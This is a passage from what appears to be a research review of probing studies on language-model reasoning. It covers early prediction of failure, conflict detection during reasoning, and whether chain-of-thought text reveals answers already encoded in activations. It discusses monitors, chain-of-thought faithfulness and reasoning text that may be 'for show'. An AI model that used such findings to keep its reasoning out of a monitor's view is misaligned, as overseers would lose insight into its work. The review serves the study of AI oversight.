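After each answer, Yuan and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 4.87 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. In 65% of wrong traces, confidence was at least 4 and the error score was above 0.5, a combination they call unfaithful. The cow problem is one of these traces, with a confidence of 5 and an error score of 0.932.

This shows that stated confidence does not reliably warn of failure. A monitor that accepted any rating of 4 or 5 would have passed all of those traces, whereas the probe would have flagged them.

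The probe learned from answer keys that the model never saw, so its score is an outside observer's prediction and doesn't show that the model hid something it knew. Nearly all the ratings were high, so the 65% mostly reflects how often the probe flags a wrong trace. Yuan and colleagues don't say how many correct traces fall in the same region, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The result also isn't evidence of early warning, because their standard probe reads the end of a finished trace. In the cow problem, the mistake is already in the text by then, and a reader can spot it by knowing how many days are in a week.

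### Predictions before the first word

If a first-step score mostly reflects difficulty, a probe should do nearly as well before the model writes that step. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems: algebra questions (AQuA), Olympiad problems, and Chinese school exercises. They ran each model once per problem with no randomness, and chose 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems so that exactly half the answers were right. The probe was a small neural network that read the activation at the last token of the prompt. The baseline was BERT, an older language model that works well as a text classifier.

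The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

| Model and problems | BERT, before the chain | Probe, before the chain | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama, school | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
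| Mistral, school | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

For Llama on the Olympiad problems, reading the entire chain made the probe's prediction no more accurate than it was before the chain began. Where accuracy rose, much of the gain could come at the end. On Mistral's AQuA chains, the probe's accuracy was still 67.4% with 90% of the chain written. BERT did well from the problem alone, and it was slightly more accurate than the probe between 60% and 90% of the way through Mistral's AQuA chains. Afzal and colleagues also seem to have picked the probe's layer by its test accuracy, which would slightly inflate the probe's results.

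They suggest that the model may have done part of the calculation early, or perhaps even found the answer. To check, they interrupted Llama on 100 problems from each set and asked for an immediate answer. Halfway through the Olympiad chains, only 28 of the 100 forced answers matched the model's final answer. So a probe could predict success with 76% accuracy at a point when the model usually couldn't yet produce its final answer. This fits a probe that detects how hard the problem is for this model much better than one that detects a finished calculation.

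Other studies have found the same kind of signal before the model starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes for mathematics and code. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, they got AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79 before any reasoning, about what Yuan and colleagues got after step 1 with a different model and different problems.

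Lugoloobi and colleagues also asked what kind of difficulty the activations represent, using competition problems rated for difficulty from human students' results. Probes predicted the human ratings (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). A model's success also seems to depend less on what is readable at the start when it reasons more. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network recovered most of the loss (0.76), so some of the information was still there in a form the linear probe missed.

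### How easy and hard problems inflate a score

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut rebuilt this result and found that the probe performed at chance between attempts at the same problem. The wide range of difficulty in David's data helps explain why. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the easiest levels of MATH and half from the hardest, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half but 32.1% of the hard half. Knowing only which half a problem came from would be enough to predict the outcome with an AUROC of about 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but problems still vary in difficulty within each half.

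David did notice that difficulty also affected the results at later positions. The probe got worse there, but mostly hard problems were left because the model had already finished the easier ones. A probe's measured performance can therefore fall or rise with position even when the information in each trace's activations stays the same. Bulut kept the sample fixed over the first 128 tokens of a different model's traces, and AUROC across problems still dropped from 0.849 after 4 tokens to 0.586 after 16. Bulut interprets the early signal as information from the prompt that fades as the model writes.

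Bulut also tested whether early signals improve on a difficulty baseline. The baseline used each problem's rated level, topic and simple counts from its text. On held-out problems it had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. The interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Token limits cause a related problem, because a chain that is cut off usually counts as wrong. On GSM8K, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that 60.6% of answers were counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. David stopped every chain at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. Yuan and colleagues list the same limit, which might be why their 72B model solved only 33% of the problems while the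 7B model from the same family solved 62%. A probe trained on such correctness labels may partly be predicting which chains will be long.

### Two attempts at the same problem

To address the difficulty objection, Yuan and colleagues had models attempt 50 problems five times each and kept the problems with both right and wrong attempts. They report the effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average error scores of wrong and correct traces divided by the spread of the scores. The last column below converts d to a rough AUROC, assuming the scores of wrong and correct traces follow bell curves of equal width.

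| Model | Problems with mixed results | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The text of the paper gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for the non-reasoning models, but its table contains the 0.13 and no 0.83. In the reasoning model, wrong traces scored slightly lower than correct ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues reasonably attribute this to having only 14 usable problems, but the results from the study's one reasoning model still don't support a signal about the attempt.

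Three of the five models show a real difference, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of 0.95 suggests. Bulut points out that this comparison used probes on full traces. The first-step result has no control for difficulty, so the claim that the model's activations already encode the coming failure at step 1 hasn't been tested against the most important alternative, that the probe is detecting how hard the problem is.

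*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* has the best evidence for an early signal about the attempt itself. Its probe read the first 48 tokens of a right and a wrong answer to the same logic question, and scored the right one better 74% of the time across 73 held-out pairs. The figure was 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a second version of the model, neither clearly different from chance.

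On the logic task, the probe may have been detecting haste. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Bulut found a similar pattern in a small part of the data. Early activations separated right from wrong attempts in only 3 of 22 problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. It seems possible to detect early that a model is about to answer without working the problem through, but a mistake in the middle of careful work may not be detectable early because the model hasn't made it yet.

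### Separation near the end

Studies that measure how far activations move, without training a probe, mostly find that correct and incorrect solutions differ late in the chain. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) compared distances between successive steps in the last layer. The early distances did not differ between correct and incorrect solutions, but activations moved significantly less between the last two steps of incorrect ones. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured the movement from each token to the next in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. Activations again moved more in correct traces, and the difference was concentrated near the end. A non-reasoning Llama model showed little of this pattern.

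Distances are a coarse measure, and a trained probe might find early differences that they miss. In many of Furuya and Tanimura's tests, trace length predicted correctness about as well as their measure did, although their measure still worked among traces of similar length.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Some failures may show early and others late. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and the rest of the trace only obscures the warning signs. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and a detector needs the whole trace.

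The method uses output probabilities rather than activations, so it also works on some closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It computes five measures of uncertainty at each token, such as the entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. It then takes the average and maximum of each measure over the first T tokens, with T between 128 and 2,048, and trains a logistic classifier on these ten numbers to predict failure. If some early window predicts failure better than the full trace does, the method treats the failures as committed and the best window as the commitment point.

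Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, some split by difficulty, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent. The same model can fall into different categories on different datasets. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was persistent on GSM8K and committed on MATH. The category also describes a whole set of traces, so it can't be used to label a single failure.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases. However, a case counts as committed only if an early window beats the full trace, so the 14 committed cases were bound to agree. The early window's pooled advantage was 0.013 in area under the precision-recall curve, a 0-to-1 measure of how well a detector catches failures with few false alarms. Choosing the best of several windows would produce some advantage by chance. The clearest cases, such as Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, show a peak followed by a decline.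 For most of the others, it is safer to conclude that the early window does about as well as the full trace.

The two time courses of Yuan and colleagues resemble these categories, with the 3B model as committed and the 7B model as persistent, but the match is untested. Thoria and colleagues used neither model, and their smallest window, 128 tokens, could cover several of Yuan and colleagues' steps. They also didn't control for problem difficulty.

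### When an attempt is actually lost

These studies all test when a detector can predict failure. Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to estimate when failure becomes nearly certain, which limits what any detector could predict. For each prefix of a trace, they took the highest success rate from that point onward. They counted an attempt as lost at the first step where this value fell to 0.1 or below. In the invented library example, 1 of 8 rollouts still succeeded after step 1, a rate of 0.125, and none did after step 2, so the attempt was lost at step 2 even though the mistake was in step 1.

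They applied this to wrong traces from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. More than half were hopeless before the model had written anything. A probe could in principle flag those at once, but it would be detecting that the problem is too hard for the model. The next largest group became hopeless partway through, usually late in the trace. In the smallest group, the model could still have reached the right answer from every prefix they checked. For the last two groups, a confident alarm at step 1 would be premature, because the model still had a real chance of success.

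Probes were also poor at locating the step where an attempt was lost. The researchers trained one to find this step in the 4B model's traces and compared it with a rule that always guesses a late step, using only the length of the trace. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it, but only under one of two training set-ups. On the 8B model, a different probe, trained to estimate the chance of success, did worse than the length rule in all five runs.

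## Can a probe detect contradictory information while the model reasons?

Probes can detect contradictory information to some extent while the model reasons. In the largest study of long traces covered here, a probe caught about half of the tokens where another model had found a conflict in the written reasoning. Other probes can usually tell contradictory passages from consistent ones before the model starts to answer. But a model can contain that signal and still answer wrongly, and nobody has yet shown that a probe finds conflicts that don't appear in the written trace.

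### In the input or in play

The main study, by Tang and colleagues, distinguishes objective conflict, which is a contradiction in the input, from effective conflict, which occurs when the model is relying on incompatible facts at a given token. If a photographed ledger and the prompt give different figures for Tuesday, the objective conflict is present throughout the trace. The effective conflict might appear only when the reasoning requires Tuesday's figure, or never if the model ignores the photo.

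Their three sources of information give three pairings, each with an example from the paper:

- **Image and memory.** A picture shows blue apples. The model lists blue among the colors in the picture, then writes that the apples are red and concludes that there are no blue ones.
- **Image and text.** A photo shows a horse-drawn tram by the sea, while the prompt describes a fire on an electric sightseeing bus. The model goes through the description and rejects what the photo contradicts.
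- **Memory and text.** The prompt asks whether a heart attack is the same as a cardiac arrest and lists five wrong answers. The model explains the difference correctly, then chooses one of the wrong answers anyway.

Three open-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters produced over 7,500 traces on such problems. Every problem contains a conflict, and the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke conflict in the reasoning, so the results can't show how often a probe would raise false alarms on ordinary inputs.

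### A probe with four classes

GPT-5 labeled the traces. It split each trace into short factual claims, checked them against the image, the prompt and a reference answer, and marked each claim as supported or as one of the three conflicts. Human annotators checked a tenth of the labels and mostly agreed with one another.

GPT-5's instructions define two of the conflict labels as mistakes. An image-memory conflict is a claim that contradicts the image because of what the model remembers, and a memory-text conflict is a claim that accepts a false assumption in the prompt. If the model had weighed the image against its memory and correctly written that the apples were blue, the claim would have been labeled as supported. For these two labels, the probe may be learning to detect false claims rather than conflict.

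The linear probe computes four scores from the activation h at each token and turns them into probabilities for the four classes, which are no conflict and the three pairings:

P = softmax(Wh + b)

Conflict tokens are so rare that a probe could be right more than 90% of the time by always answering "no conflict". Training therefore uses a weighted loss, summed over tokens:

loss = −Σ w(z) × log P(z)

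where z is the token's labeled class and w(z) is larger for rarer classes. A mistake on a conflict token costs roughly 8 to 12 times as much as the same mistake on an ordinary one.

### How well it works token by token

Tang and colleagues' main AUROCs, 0.93 to 0.99, are based on the highest token score in each labeled stretch of text. A monitor running during generation wouldn't have the start and end points of those stretches. When the researchers scored all tokens separately, the linear probe's AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.97.

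When the probe had to choose a class for each token, it missed 46.6% of conflict tokens, and 67.1% of those in the image-memory pairing. It also flagged 11.3% of the tokens without a conflict. At those rates, in a trace of 1,000 tokens with 50 conflict tokens, it would flag about 27 tokens correctly and 107 incorrectly.

Some of the misses may come from the labels. Every token in a conflicting claim gets the conflict label, but the signal may appear at only one word, such as the color the model gives the apples. That would explain why the highest score in a stretch of tokens works so much better than the individual scores.

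### From tokens to the type of conflict

Tang and colleagues identify the type of objective conflict by counting the tokens that the probe assigns to each pairing over the whole trace and choosing the pairing with the most. In the blue-apple trace, the probe labeled 48 tokens as image-memory, 2 as image-text and none as memory-text, so the count gives the right type. Counting correctly identified every memory-text trace in two of the models. It was less accurate on the pairings that involve images, and in one model it misclassified 25.1% of image-text traces as image-memory.

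Scattered errors matter less in a total, but the probe could also have identified the type of conflict without detecting conflict itself. Each pairing draws its problems from its own source and has its own prompt format. All the memory-text prompts include the question "Is it because of the following reasons?" before a list of wrong answers, and all the image-memory prompts require the same four-part response. Probes can learn such differences very well, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* found with probes for types of reasoning.

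The token results fit this explanation. The probe missed nearly half of all conflict tokens, but when it detected a conflict, it classified the type correctly for 99.4% of memory-text tokens and 94.8% of image-text tokens. Prompt format can't explain how the probe separates conflict tokens from other tokens in the same trace, so the detection result, though weaker, is better evidence of a conflict signal.

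### Where in the layers

In the two 7B models, which have 28 layers, the signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22. In the Llama model, which has 40 layers, it stayed strong as late as layer 39. Tang and colleagues describe this as a shared "conflict encoding stage" at 70 to 80% of the model's depth, but layer 39 is almost at the end. Activations there feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, so the Llama probe may partly be detecting the word the model is about to write.

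Earlier work on text alone found the signal near the middle layers. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B a question with a passage that either agreed with its memory or contradicted it. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished the two cases with about 90% accuracy and worked best at layer 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, worked best at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model registers the conflict first and picks a source afterwards, though the order of the two peaks is only weak evidence for that.

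### Pushing the model toward one source

Tang and colleagues also tried to change which source the model follows, in three ways:

1. Contrastive decoding computes the next-token scores once with the real image and once with a blank one, then adds 0.8 times the difference to the scores for the real image. This favors words that depend on the image.
2. Steering acts at the layer where the probe works best. Its direction is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of token, such as those that follow the image and those that follow the text.
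3. Probe-guided control takes the five most likely next tokens, runs the model one step ahead with each, and prefers the tokens after which the probe sees no conflict.

A push is "forward" if it goes toward the image in the two image pairings, or toward memory in the memory-text pairing. Another model checked the output's claims against the chosen source. Forward pushes generally helped. Probe-guided control cut obvious errors by about 30%, and contrastive decoding halved the contradicted claims in the image-memory pairing. Reverse pushes mostly had no effect or made the output match the chosen source less well.

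Tang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to push a model toward the source it already favors than away from it. However, they chose the forward direction according to which source is right in their benchmark and did not measure which source each model preferred. The model followed its memory in the apple trace and the prompt in the heart-attack trace, so in both cases it went against the source they assumed it favored. The safer conclusion is that these methods push models toward the truth more easily than away from it. This is unsurprising for probe-guided control, because many of the tokens the probe learned to label as conflicts belong to false claims.

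Whether a model answers from the text or from memory can also depend on how the question presents its subject. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a text that contradicted a known fact about a celebrity, building or artwork, and identified the subject by either name or picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time if given the name and 83% if given a picture. Most of the other models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and chain of thought did little to close it. According to Paraselli and colleagues, the gap arises because the model needs more layers to identify the subject from a picture, and by then the text can no longer suppress the remembered fact.

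Tang and colleagues report that their interventions cut the frequency of conflict by up to 80%. That figure comes from image-text problems in one 7B model, where probe-guided control reduced the share of conflict tokens from 10% to 2%. In the Llama model the share hardly changed. The same probe chose the tokens and counted the conflicts, so some reduction was almost guaranteed. The drop in obvious errors is more convincing, because a separate model judged them.

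### Passages that disagree with each other

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied contradictions among several passages in the prompt. Their dataset has 5,781 problems of six types. They also made a conflict-free version of each problem by keeping the question and removing some of the evidence.

| Type | Example of the conflict | What stays in the consistent version |
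|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | True and false claims about a drug for lung scarring in mice | The true claims |
| Inferential | Premises that lead to opposite conclusions about whether a conductor loved music | The original premises |
| Temporal | Two universities that a researcher attended at different times | Passages that fit one date |
| Granularity | A broad diagnosis and a more specific one | One level of detail |
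| Perspective | Arguments for and against a longer school day | One side |
| Ambiguity | A musician and a rugby player, both called Peter Cusack | One person |

The first three types have a right answer, and the other three call for a balanced summary.

Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish the conflicting version of an input from the consistent one. The probes use the last token of the input, so they measure objective conflict before any reasoning starts. For most conflict types, they reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest, while inferential conflicts and misinformation became detectable in later layers.

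Matched pairs are a better control than Tang and colleagues had, because both versions contain the same question. But the consistent version has fewer passages, so a probe could succeed by detecting the shorter prompt. Temporal problems average only 2.26 passages, so removing the conflict will often leave one. This might explain why a probe can detect temporal conflicts so early, even though Yang and colleagues class 93.5% of them as implicit, meaning that finding them takes at least two steps of inference.

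Length can't be the whole explanation, because the probe stayed near chance on news articles from outlets with different politics, even though the consistent version of that set also drops articles. These articles differ in what they emphasize and leave out, but no sentence in one directly contradicts a sentence in another. The probe did much better on a second set of perspective conflicts, where the passages openly took opposite sides. So the signal may be weakest for conflicts that a reader would also find hardest to spot.

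### Does noticing a conflict help to resolve it?

A probe's ability to detect a conflict doesn't reliably predict whether the model will answer correctly. Temporal conflicts were among the first that probes could detect in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model answered only 19.5% of them correctly, a lower share than for misinformation (27.5%) or inferential conflicts (24.8%). GPT-OSS-20B had similar probe curves but answered 63.2% of the temporal problems correctly. These comparisons are between whole categories and models, so a model could still do better on the problems within a category where its signal is clearer.

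Yang and colleagues blame much of the failure on the order of the passages. They estimated each passage's contribution to a summary by removing different combinations of passages and measuring how much less likely the summary became. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of ambiguity problems, which have about three passages on average, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total contribution. When the researchers shuffled the passages, whichever came first still dominated.

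They then steered the model's activations toward the average of its activations when given each passage alone. Steering at every token raised Llama's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones. Steering in a different direction, which strengthens the model's reliance on the prompt as a whole, also raised temporal accuracy to 34.7%, so much of the first method's temporal gain may have little to do with passage order. Both methods change how the model uses the evidence rather than amplifying the conflict signal.

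Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested more directly whether a readable signal affects the choice of source. They gave models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, presented either as definite or as an unverified rumor. The models followed the claim more often when it sounded authoritative. The researchers found a direction in the activations that represents this authority and, at eight layers, swapped the values along it between the two versions of the prompt. Making the swap in both versions closed 68% of the gap in behavior in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. The unmodified models therefore seem to use this information when they choose a source.

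In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on learning the direction from the same task. A direction learned from facts about states could identify authority in prompts about countries almost perfectly, and the reverse also worked, with AUROCs of at least 0.995. But changing the activations along either direction at a single layer had almost no influence on the answer. The effect was at most 0.038, while the wording itself produced a gap of 0.45 to 0.49.

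### Does the probe find anything the text doesn't show?

GPT-5 could assign Tang and colleagues' labels only where the trace contained a claim to check. Suppose the model in the ledger problem represents both 375 and 357 in its activations, then uses 375 for Tuesday without comment. Because 375 matches the photo, GPT-5 would label every token as free of conflict, and a response from the probe would count as a false positive. Training on such labels teaches the probe to ignore silent conflicts, which are the ones it would be most useful to detect, and testing on those labels can't show whether it detects any.

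The probe might still provide information that the written trace doesn't. GPT-5 had the image and the reference answer, but a text monitor that reads only "the apples are red" can't tell that this is false. The probe might also respond at the start of a claim, before there is enough text to judge. Neither advantage is established, because Tang and colleagues didn't compare their probe with a text monitor or measure how early in a claim it responds.

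*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) compares a probe with a text check. Yen changed a year in biographies of famous people and told Qwen2.5-7B to break them into separate claims and correct any errors. Some claims restored the true year and others copied the false one. A probe trained on a different set of conflicts between passages and memory separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. A language model that checked each claim against the biography scored 0.998. Yen points out that the labels make this task easy for a text check, so the result doesn't show that the probe is weak, but it leaves almost no room for the probe to improve on the text check.

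Yen also tested random directions in the activations. At the last layer, 95% of them had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. After correction for the number of layers tested, the trained probe beat random directions only at that layer, and only for some ways of sampling them. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that conflict probes trained on edited facts also worked on retrieved documents, so transfer between datasets may be possible, but Yen's result shows that a high AUROC on a new dataset isn't enough to establish it.

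A better test for silent conflict would keep the written trace the same and change only the source. Researchers could show a model a picture that fits its memory or one that contradicts it, then feed it the same sentences about a bowl of fruit in both cases. They could then test the probe on kinds of conflict absent from its training data. A monitor that sees only the text would give both traces the same score, so any difference in the probe's scores would have to come from information outside the text.

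## Does the written reasoning show what the activations already encode?

The written reasoning often doesn't show what the activations already encode, at least when the question is easy. On general-knowledge questions, a probe can usually predict a large reasoning model's final answer from the start of the chain, well before the text favors any option. On hard science questions, predictions from the probe and from the text improve more nearly together. The text is therefore a poor record of when an answer formed. It's harder to tell whether the text after that point is for show, because a model with an early answer may still be checking it.

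### Three ways to read the same prefix

Boppana and colleagues made the fullest comparison, using two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers cut each reasoning trace at many points and used three methods to predict, from the prefix alone, which of the four options the model would give as its final answer.

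The first method was forced answering. For R1, the researchers inserted the marker that ends its reasoning and then the opening of a formatted answer, so that the next token should be a letter. They used the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the prediction. This method needs no training, but it measures what the model can answer when interrupted, which may depend on computation it does only at that moment. Interruption can also disrupt a model's answers. In two smaller models distilled from R1, forced answers became worse predictors in the second half of the trace, even though the probes improved.

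The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to look for phrases such as "this seems correct" and not to solve the question itself.

The probes pooled information from the whole prefix. In its simplest form, an attention probe gives each option k the score

score(k) = Σ a(t) × (v(k)·h(t)), with a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(s))

where h(t) is the activation at token t and both sums run over all tokens in the prefix. Training learns q, which sets how much each token counts, and v(k), which sets how a token bears on option k. Boppana and colleagues trained on prefixes of random length, so the probe had to work anywhere in the trace.

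The best probe on R1 predicted the final answer to 88.0% of MMLU questions, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on single tokens was correct for 31.9%, where chance is about 28%. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to copy the answer into every token.

An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, so the probe trained on real labels wasn't just memorizing. But because R1 is usually correct, the probe could have learned to predict the correct option rather than R1's choice. Han and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. It also beat its baseline by 40 percentage points at positions before the text had mentioned any option letter.

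Han and colleagues had less success with a 7B model distilled from R1. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning, their probe was 29.4% accurate, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. The probe took only 64 tokens at a time as input, so the model may have had an early answer that the probe missed.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, R1's probe and forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize this by dividing each trace into twenty equal parts and averaging

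|slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

over them. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the trace and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.90. The first gains 0.10 and the second 0.60, so the measure is about 0.5. If it's near zero, both methods gain equally from the added text, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine reasoning.

| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answers vs. monitor |
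|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers conclude that models settle easy questions early and work out hard ones in the text. R1 fits this very well, but GPT-OSS fits it only partly, since its figure for hard questions is still about half its figure for easy ones. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, which might have made the probes slower there. However, forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

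The measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answers were still ahead of the monitor, so R1's score of 0.012 doesn't mean that its text disclosed everything.

How easy a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, average probe accuracy was 55% for a 1.5B model distilled from R1, 64% for the 7B version, 73% for the 32B version and 88% for R1 itself. The smaller models also showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor, particularly in the first half of the trace. They seem to need written reasoning for questions that R1 can answer from memory.

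The gap shows only what the text discloses, and an outsider could know more than that. A capable model could answer an easy MMLU question itself and would usually match R1's choice without seeing any of R1's reasoning. The monitor's instructions told it not to do this, and Boppana and colleagues don't report how accurate such guesses would be. Their result is good evidence that R1 has an answer before it writes one down, but weaker evidence that a monitor needs activations to predict that answer.

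### When the text expresses doubt

If a model wrote "wait, let me reconsider" just as often when its answer was settled as when it wasn't, those words would be a performance. To test this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below it. There were 215 of these among 522 traces. Gemini then marked three kinds of turning point in the text:

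| Turning points per step | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Written doubt was more than twice as common where the probe was less confident. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 instances per step in confident traces and 0.096 in others. So the written reasoning carries some information about the model's state. The abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe is too strong, because the confident traces still contained about one every 50 steps.

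It is much less clear whether written reconsiderations coincide with internal changes. The researchers counted a probe shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between two steps, and looked for turning points in the text within ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond, that relationship disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the size of shift required. A reader can therefore take frequent doubt as a sign that the answer is unsettled, but can't use a particular "wait" to locate the moment when the model's leading answer changed.

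### Stopping at the probe's answer

If the probe already predicts the final answer, the model could stop there. Boppana and colleagues simulated a rule that ends the trace once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and then takes the probe's answer as final. The savings they report differ within the paper:

| | Tokens saved, MMLU | Tokens saved, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | up to 80% | up to 30% |
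| Main text | 68% | 50% |

The main text uses a threshold of 95% for MMLU and 80% for GPQA-Diamond, and in both cases R1 keeps 97% of its original accuracy. The abstract reports "similar accuracy" without giving a threshold. Different thresholds could explain the discrepancy, but the main-text figures are safer to cite because they show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the saving.

These savings are much larger than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose probe could stop a trace only after the model had written an answer. The attention probe can supply the answer itself, but only because there are four fixed options. Stopping early also requires the probe's confidence to be reliable on new questions. R1's probe stayed well calibrated on GPQA-Diamond, but GPT-OSS's became overconfident.

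### The sentence that settles the answer

A probe can predict a model's final answer before the model would give it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about arithmetic. Probes could read information about carries within the chain, but the answer the model gave when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end.

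In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer each time. They tested three reasoning models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH traces, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so confidence usually rose mainly in one jump.

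The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problems. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. Boppana and colleagues emphasized difficulty, but the two findings may not conflict, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could solve without reasoning. That would have removed most of the easy recall questions behind the MMLU result.

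They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it. In the other, they kept the full trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
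|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. But in the second condition, heavy changes to the later text still altered 28% of the answers, although the original derivation remained available to the model. The later text can therefore influence the answer, even if it normally just confirms it.

Models also differ in how much they use their chains. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* corrupted single steps in the chains of three small non-reasoning models and measured how much the correct answer's lead over its closest rival fell. On one set of logic puzzles, the lead fell by 84% in Llama-3.1-8B but grew by about half in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's chain therefore seems to have been hindering it, even though it solved 99% of the puzzles.

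### What the 61.9% figure measures

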